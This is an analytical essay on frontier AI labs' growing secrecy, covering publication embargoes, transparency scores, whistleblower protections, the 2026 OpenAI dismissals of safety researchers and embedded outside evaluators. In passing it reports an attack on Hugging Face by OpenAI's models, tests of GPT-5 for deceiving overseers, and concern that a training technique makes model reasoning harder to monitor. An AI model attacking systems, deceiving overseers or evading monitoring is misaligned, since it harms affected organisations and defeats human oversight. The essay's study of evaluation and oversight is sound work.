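A company can control its staff strictly and still explain its methods. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports, yet in 2025 it published a detailed account of how it trained its R1 model, first online and later in *Nature*. The leading American labs, which used to explain their methods, began withholding the best ones in 2023, about a year before OpenAI started tightening its security.

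### From open papers to thin reports

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design. It was also fairly open at the time, and its 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, number of layers and the mix of text used to train it.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, ran to about 100 pages but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

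In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Slashdot (2023). About three months earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which used the transformer, a design that Google had published. A DeepMind researcher later said they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today, according to a Financial Times report described by Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

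### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the best-known example of publication review. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that managers consider strategic have to wait six months. Researchers also need several approvals before they can publish (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025).

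According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind refused to release sensitive information about Gemini (Google's main family of models) or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind also blocked some papers that exposed flaws in competitors' models, for fear of seeming hostile.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. Google does not appear to have published the rules or announced any replacement. In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) still described the 2025 rules.

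A researcher whose paper is embargoed for six months may lose credit for the idea if other groups are working on it too. If the chance that another group publishes it is 10 per cent each month, the chance over six months is 47 per cent. The company loses less, because it can use the idea in its products in the meantime.

The embargo may not keep the idea from competitors for the full six months either. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people at top labs tend to say secrecy makes no difference to progress, because researchers change companies so quickly that the work might as well be public. The lab in the earlier example, which loses 20 people a year who know a valuable method, would lose ten of them during a six-month embargo.

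A researcher who changes jobs takes ideas to one company, usually a rich one, while a paper also reaches universities and small firms, so secrecy probably hurts them more than the competitors it is aimed at. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Albergotti that keeping research private was "a shame", though understandable. Albergotti took him to believe that it slows the field, but Hassabis did not estimate by how much.

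Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and is used by scientists around the world. So far, DeepMind has continued to announce scientific work. In September 2026 it presented a predictive map of every possible one-letter change in human DNA and a new weather model. Neither is a generative AI product like Gemini, so these releases don't show that DeepMind has relaxed its stricter rules.

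### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still publish

Anthropic, founded in 2021, has never published a full account of how it trains its Claude models. In 2023 it said that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It publishes much more about safety and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security protections and released free software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. The software works on models whose weights are already public, so it reveals little about Claude. In a 2024 study, Anthropic examined one of its own commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and described the method and results at length without disclosing the model's size.

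OpenAI publishes safety research and long reports on the tests it runs before releasing a model. It described its response to the Hugging Face attack in some detail, although the episode was embarrassing. It discloses much less about how it trains its models. When it released o1 in September 2024, OpenAI hid the model's raw step-by-step reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

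Labs can evidently maintain strict security and still publish in detail on some subjects. They may still publish safety research because sharing it does little to help competitors and may earn them credit with regulators and recruits. A competitor that copies a safety test, for example, does not get a better product from it. The line between safety research and commercially useful research is not always clear, however, since a study of why a model makes mistakes may also help a competitor build one that makes fewer.

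Meta's change is harder to attribute to fear of theft, because the company was giving its weights away. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 reported how much text and how many chips the company had used for training, and described many of the problems it ran into. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a comparable paper, so outsiders learned much less about how the model was made.

### Counting papers and disclosures

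There doesn't seem to be a public count that consistently tracks each lab's papers from year to year. In 2022, DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to research by the start-up Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. Comparing that with a similar figure for 2026 would show whether DeepMind has lost influence, though its share could also fall simply because other institutions published more.

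For a recent study of start-ups, John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done, and his team searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. The study leaves out Google and Meta. The team counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, usually a sign of a leading role in the work.

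*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI startups it examined had never published a research paper. The others had published 2,077 between them, including 688 preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Together, the startups produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. Many of the citations probably go to papers from its more open years. The totals cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether OpenAI now publishes less. They also exclude blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to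 check its results and build on them.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, allows a comparison over time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the first average and explains how the method changed after 2023, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the latest average. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) details who supplied the information in 2025.

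| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers prepared the other six | 40 |

Much of the 2024 rise came from the change of method. Companies revealed new information relevant to almost 17 of the 100 questions on average. Without that information, the average might have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports on their own models, but Anthropic did not.

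The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because the researchers revised the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French company, from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Adding companies cannot explain those two falls, but the new questions might. Meta had the highest score in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

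The index covers more than research publication. One of its original questions was about what companies pay the people who label their data, and security concerns can hardly explain withholding that. In 2025 companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people start using the models. They might withhold details of their training data to protect them from spies, but they might also do so to avoid copyright claims.

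Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models, perhaps because business customers insist on knowing. However, the labs most worth stealing from are mostly in the less open group, so this pattern does not rule out security as a reason.

### Theft, competition, danger and reputation

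A lab may withhold research to protect it from theft, stay ahead of competitors, prevent harm or avoid embarrassment. The order of events helps distinguish the first two motives. Google published the transformer, so competitors didn't need to steal it. A lab has a secret method to protect only after it decides not to publish, so tighter security may result from withholding research rather than cause it.

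The dates at OpenAI fit this explanation. It stopped describing its training methods in 2023 and began tightening security in 2024. A hacker got into its messaging systems around the time of the GPT-4 report, but the company cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out the details.

Most of the evidence about Google DeepMind also points to competition. Its scientists told the Financial Times that the rules protected the company's lead, and Hassabis blamed "commercial pressure". Preventing theft is unlikely to be the main reason for the embargo, because a foreign intelligence service could read the paper after six months. A six-month lead might still matter to a government, but it is a more natural goal for a company preparing to launch a product.

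Patents offer AI companies little alternative to secrecy. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas quoted by 许, says drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid for it, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

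There is less evidence that fear of theft has kept labs from publishing research papers. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its safety roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, but those passages were security plans, not research. Монахова reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic и Google остановили исследования по кибербезопасности* that the three labs have paused cybersecurity research at the request of US intelligence agencies. This gives the government direct influence over what labs study, which goes further than a ban on publishing. The agencies may have worried about theft, the harm the research itself could do, or both.

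In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months, saying it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Anthropic cited a less direct danger in 2023, when it said that sharing its methods could speed up AI development everywhere. Its continued publication of safety research supports that explanation. But withholding its methods also protects its business, and Anthropic itself sells increasingly capable models, so danger cannot be shown to be the only reason.

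Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now fear that whole models are too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). That is a good reason to keep the weights private, and perhaps the training method too, but not to hide evidence of the danger. Even so, secrecy may not prevent the harm. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted by 许, thinks that both published and secret AI research could speed up the development of harmful models.

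Reputation best explains why DeepMind withheld papers in which Gemini did worse than competitors' models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also describes this practice. Such a comparison might contain no method worth stealing, but it could still lead customers to leave Google, so there is a commercial motive too. Reputation also explains why DeepMind blocked papers about competitors' flaws, if its managers really were trying not to look hostile. A security team might instead delay such a paper to give the competitor time to fix the flaw.

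A lab may publish a document late for reasons that have nothing to do with spies or trade secrets. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but had not published it a week later. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The companies may simply have rushed the products out before finishing the documents, though this would still break a promise.

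### Wartime secrecy orders

Research that a lab withholds cannot help outsiders, whatever the lab's motive. US patent secrecy during the Second World War provides a way to estimate how much this matters. From July 1940, the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, and it withheld the patent until the order ended. Anyone who broke an order risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

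Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so secret patents are not directly comparable with ordinary ones. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, therefore used the filing date, which affected how long an invention stayed secret. An invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and technical field, then checked whether long secrecy made later patents less likely to cite the invention. Such citations identify closely related inventions, so they roughly measure how much other people built on an idea.

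Gross found no clear effect for patents as a whole, but he did find one among inventors and firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office. After he allowed for trends in ordinary patents, their secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference came from citations by others, not from firms citing their own earlier work, which suggests that secrecy was responsible, since a firm could still read its own secret patents. Inventions that officials had considered but decided not to make secret showed no such pattern.

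Contractors' inventions showed no detectable loss. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and this may have helped others build on it.

The gap in follow-on inventions was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and later faded, so Gross describes a missing generation of inventions. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved away from the affected fields, and some had not returned by 1960. Small firms without government contracts were the most likely to leave. Du Pont's product catalogues from 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents.

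But secrecy also seems to have worked. New technical terms from the secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders ended. Gross could not tell whether foreign spies had learned of the inventions anyway, since spies were unlikely to publish what they learned.

The orders delayed a typical patent from 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years, five times as long as DeepMind's embargo. This suggests that never publishing a paper does more harm than publishing it six months late. But AI research moves much faster than 1940s chemistry did, so six months could matter more now. The patent records also contain no citations before 1947, so they don't show what people built on these inventions during the war.

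Gross's findings about firms' incentives are less relevant to AI labs, because a lab can use a secret training method in every model it sells, whereas a wartime firm often could not sell its secret invention. The findings about harm to outsiders are more likely to apply, because a university researcher cannot build on a method that nobody outside the lab has seen.

### How much pay makes up for not publishing?

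When a lab stops publishing, its researchers also lose the chance to get public credit for their work. Economists have tried to estimate what that credit is worth to scientists by looking at how much pay they will give up to publish.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the multiple job offers that each biologist in its sample received. Offers from employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less, so many scientists were in effect giving up salary for the freedom to publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would have been misleading, because the ablest tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

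People vary widely around this average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in whether they allowed publishing. Some wanted much more money to give up publishing, while others saw writing papers as a burden. Their later survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD students, published as *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), found that over a third of those most likely to go into industry would give up publishing without extra pay, while others would refuse to at almost any salary.

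This helps explain how a secretive lab can still recruit. If it hires people who care little about publishing, it doesn't need to pay them extra to give it up. But students who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top universities, wanted more pay to forgo publishing. A lab that hires only people who don't mind secrecy may therefore miss some of the best candidates.

AI labs pay enough to cover what researchers typically want in return for not publishing. At the upper end of Stern's estimate, a researcher who would accept $600,000 a year at a lab that allowed publishing would want about $800,000 at one that did not. The extra $200,000 is small beside the $100 million offers from Meta that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his employees were refusing in August 2025, according to Fortune. However, Stern's estimate comes from biologists who earned far less, and someone who already earns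 millions may want a much larger raise to give up publishing.

The refusals also show that some people will not leave for money. But Anthropic keeps its training methods secret too, so those who stayed presumably did not stay for the freedom to publish them. They may have believed in the company's aims, liked their colleagues or expected their shares to rise further in value.

Recent departures from DeepMind suggest that many researchers value other things more than publishing. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures from the firm Zeki Data in Nolan's 2026 article. Most therefore joined large companies that also keep important methods private. A few may have left because of publishing restrictions but found no employer offering both openness and enough computing power.

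How much a publishing ban hurts researchers also depends on why they want to publish. Well-known researchers can get job offers without writing another paper because other labs already know their work. Someone who joins a secret project straight after a PhD may have little to show the next employer, and high pay compensates for that only while the job lasts. Junior researchers therefore probably have more to lose from a ban than the famous ones whose complaints reach the newspapers.

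## Can staff still raise concerns and work with outside evaluators?

Evaluators and regulators learn about a lab partly by talking to its staff. An evaluator may need to know how the lab ran a test, or an employee may want to tell a regulator that the lab skipped one. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling information. Two of them say the company told them the problem was how they dealt with outside safety organisations.

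### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the attack independently. The company let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, look at internal records, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

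On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they answered the allegations they had heard. Each also posted a short account on X.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
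| Balesni | Tests for misaligned behaviour; talks with other companies about monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Co-led the programme that sets out the case for a model being safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

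All three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The article raised concerns that the technique made the model harder to monitor. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of bad behaviour. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep that reasoning readable, and the three said the article had undermined this work.

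OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

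OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo by an unnamed research leader and said staff had received it before the three researchers went public. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the research leader wrote. The leader also "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to go ahead with plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, keep models' reasoning readable, and let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts under clear rules.

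Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They wanted answers by 13 November, along with a promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information.

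### What remains in dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that Korbak's job involved METR, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. The main dispute is whether any of them gave confidential information to outsiders. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it or which rule forbade sharing it.

The Signal chats do not show whether anyone leaked secrets, because someone who routinely protects private conversations might also use disappearing messages. The setting also deletes evidence that could clear an innocent person. A company may have good reasons to ban such messages for work, including legal duties to keep records, but breaking that ban is different from leaking a secret. OpenAI had allowed Redwood to see records of the Hugging Face attack, so contact with someone at Redwood was not suspicious in itself.

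An independent investigator could easily check some of the claims. The IT department should have a record of Wang's requests to remove her access, and the executive should have her message. Korbak's case depends more on timing. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still developing policies for the investigation while it was under way, so the independent investigator would need to know which rules applied on the day Korbak sent each message.

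OpenAI could have caught real violations and still treated these researchers more harshly because their work was inconvenient. The best test would be to compare them with employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. If those employees got warnings, the case for retaliation would be much stronger, but if OpenAI fired them too, the researchers' firings would look more like ordinary enforcement.

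The discovery of the recording device in OpenAI's conference room may also have made executives less forgiving when they decided on the dismissals, though there is no public evidence that it did. Staff found the device on 30 September, the day before news of the dismissals broke. A thorough investigation of three people had presumably begun earlier.

### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals have had a chilling effect, meaning that people keep quiet about things they are allowed to say because they fear punishment. This is plausible, because researchers who don't know what the offence was may avoid anything that might resemble it, including ordinary technical conversations with evaluators. If OpenAI had fired someone for emailing a training method to a friend, researchers would know to avoid that specifically.

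But the three have an interest in how people see their dismissals, and they don't quote any current employee who has stopped speaking up, though they may know of some and be protecting them. OpenAI's denial is no better evidence of whether staff are afraid, because they can be frightened even if the company had good reasons for all three dismissals.

Before the dismissals, AI researchers had been unusually outspoken. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticising company strategy in public and influencing it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several employees still there endorsed his concerns. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the development of frontier AI. The article appeared on 2 October, before the dismissals, so it is mainly evidence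 of how freely people spoke until then.

Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is also safer than answering an evaluator's question alone, and it doesn't have to reveal any company information. Researchers could therefore remain outspoken on X while becoming much more guarded with METR, and outsiders could easily miss the change.

An anonymous survey could help show whether the dismissals made staff more cautious. Suppose 80 per cent of OpenAI's safety staff said in September that they would discuss a worrying result with an approved evaluator, and 60 per cent said so in November. If the figure at Anthropic fell from 80 to 75 per cent over the same period, about 15 points of OpenAI's 20-point fall would be specific to OpenAI. But the dismissals might not be the cause. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan over the recorder on 9 October, a day after the three published their letter,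 and the arrest could have had the same effect. The survey would therefore have to ask people why they had become more cautious.

Evaluators could also say whether OpenAI staff now take longer to answer questions or insist on having a lawyer present. The number of internal complaints would be harder to interpret, since a fall could mean that people are afraid or have less to complain about. If the number stayed the same but many more complaints were anonymous, fear would be the more likely explanation.

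### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation two years earlier. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its long-term safety team, over an alleged leak. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign states stealing its weights and algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members and received a formal warning for it. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

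He said the alleged leak was a planning document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything he considered sensitive, and that colleagues often shared documents this way. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a blog post about the interview, notes that he had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation, and warns that this is only his side of the story. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

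Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed he was following normal practice. Both disputes suggest that OpenAI and some of its safety researchers disagreed about what researchers could show trusted outsiders. Written rules on which details to remove, and who must approve the result, might have prevented either dispute. However, OpenAI says its policies were already clear in 2026.

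Aschenbrenner wanted more security, so his case was not a clash between a researcher who valued openness and managers who valued secrecy. If his account is right, OpenAI used a confidentiality rule against someone who had warned that its secrets were unsafe. Such treatment could weaken security by discouraging staff from reporting problems, such as unlocked doors or shared passwords, that they are often the first to notice. Yet other OpenAI employees continued to complain to executives about security after his dismissal, Reuters reported in November 2026.

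### Contracts that forbid criticism

A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal secret information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if they reveal nothing secret. A former employee who says "the chief executive cares more about speed than safety" may break a non-disparagement agreement without breaching confidentiality.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. It banned them from criticizing the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. After Piper made the terms public, OpenAI said it had never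 taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

On 1 July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to the government. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people telling the agency about possible breaches of securities law. Senator Charles Grassley later cited the whistleblowers' letter. Five other senators asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

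In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that many staff at Google DeepMind's London lab had signed contracts banning them from criticising the company, even after they left. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Staff have also petitioned managers to remove the clause.

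Google told the Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The company has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed existing ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee argued that if the clause cannot be enforced, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

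Google's reply offers nothing to people who still work there. An employee who might want to criticise the company in five years also cannot rely on a spokesperson's remark as they could on an amended contract, because the company can change its plans. Since Google is willing to hire new researchers without the clause, it is hard to see what it would lose by releasing existing ones from it.

These contracts are weak evidence that security has silenced staff. A ban on criticism mainly protects a company's reputation, and a lab could drop it without making its weights or methods easier to steal. OpenAI dropped its ban in 2024, the same year it began tightening security. The confidentiality agreements are more relevant because they protect methods, but they can also stop people from giving evidence for criticisms they are otherwise free to make.

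### What whistleblower laws cover

In California, an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, but not in retaliation for certain reports. Since January 2026, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected AI lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem.

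The employee must reasonably believe either that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

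An employee who sues must show that their report of a concern probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large labs must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An older California law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably suspect their employer has broken a law or regulation. Like SB 53, it protects reports to the government and to people with authority inside the company. It does not generally protect reports to a newspaper.

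Unlike the other two laws, a 2016 federal law directly addresses the danger that a lab will sue someone for revealing a trade secret. It gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, and those that don't lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee.

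European laws go further in some circumstances. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can protect someone who goes public if official reports have failed or there is an imminent danger to the public. British law, which applies to DeepMind's London staff, voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Protected disclosures include reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, and in narrow circumstances they can be made to the press. The law would not protect general criticism, such as a former employee calling Google arrogant.

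The labs also have their own policies. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January prohibits retaliation, confirms that staff may report to government agencies, and lets them complain anonymously through an Integrity Line set up in April 2024. It still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected reports, a rule the company justifies partly by national security. OpenAI's security team is among those that handle reports of possible violations. That may suit a complaint about weak passwords, but an employee who fears being taken for a leaker might hesitate to use a channel the security team can see.

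The Information reported that Anthropic had taken similar steps before OpenAI. Both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded in Berlin, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### One report, five possible recipients

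Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian lab discovers that the lab released a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires. Under SB 53, the lab must follow that framework, so she reasonably suspects a violation. Her evidence is an eight-page document, and two of the pages describe a secret training method.

| Who receives the document | Does SB 53 forbid the lab to punish her? | Is she immune under trade-secret law? |
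|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | She has kept the secret inside the company |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes, if she reports in confidence and only for that purpose |
| Her own lawyer | SB 53 does not mention lawyers | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A friend at METR | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

She could remove the two pages about the training method before talking to her friend. This would make a trade-secret claim less likely, but the other six pages would probably still be confidential, and the lab could fire her for sharing them. She would be safer sending all eight pages to the attorney general than sending six to an expert, even though the expert might understand them better.

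Her protection also depends on her job. An engineer who works on the lab's shopping assistant and comes across the same document is probably not covered by SB 53, but the older California law should protect his report because he suspects a violation.

If the lab had broken no law, he would have much weaker protection. Suppose he found that it had connected a dangerous model to poorly protected computers, but neither its framework nor any regulation forbade this. The older law would not help him. A safety researcher could still rely on SB 53 if the danger were serious enough, but she might have trouble claiming federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in her report, because that immunity requires a suspected violation of law.

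Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organisations, which SB 53 does not list among the recipients of protected disclosures. The law might help them if they could show that concerns they had raised inside the company contributed to their dismissals. It would give much less protection to the conversations with METR, even though Korbak's job required him to have them.

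In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, current and former staff asked labs to fill this gap. Their requests included an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that trade secrets needed protection. Labs could agree to such a channel without a new law, though they would have to trust the organisation to keep those secrets.

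### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have given evaluators more formal access while tightening security. METR's list of assessments made with companies' cooperation starts with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and included Claude Opus 5.5 by September 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 for dangerous abilities such as hacking and deceiving its overseers.

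Earlier in 2026, METR assessed several companies under terms that gave the companies considerable control over publication. The companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR wrote each company a private report, and that the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public one.

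Anthropic's terms are now looser, at least for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

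OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The change from approval to redaction matters when the company and the evaluator disagree about what to publish. A company that must approve each non-public fact can keep an embarrassing one secret by refusing, whereas a company that can only remove certain kinds of information has to let the rest of the report come out. But almost everything inside a lab is confidential in some sense, so a broadly interpreted right to redact could work much like a veto.

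For example, an assessor might write that a lab had switched off its safety monitors in 12 of 400 training runs. The lab could reasonably object to revealing its number of training runs, since competitors might learn something about its plans. Replacing the figures with "3 per cent" would hide the total and keep the finding, so removing the whole sentence would mostly protect the lab's reputation.

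Delays can also be reasonable. If an assessor finds a flaw that hackers could use, the lab needs time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. The same delay would do more harm if customers were already using a dangerous model and did not know about the problem. An assessor may formally be free to refuse OpenAI's request, but will still depend on the company for future access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure, although companies give it free access to their models.

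Embedding assessors in a lab cannot fully replace informal conversations with its staff, because assessors need to know what to ask for. A researcher who mentions over lunch that a test gave strange results may be more useful to them than many more documents. If staff need permission for that conversation, or think they might lose their jobs over it, an embedded assessor could still miss the problem.

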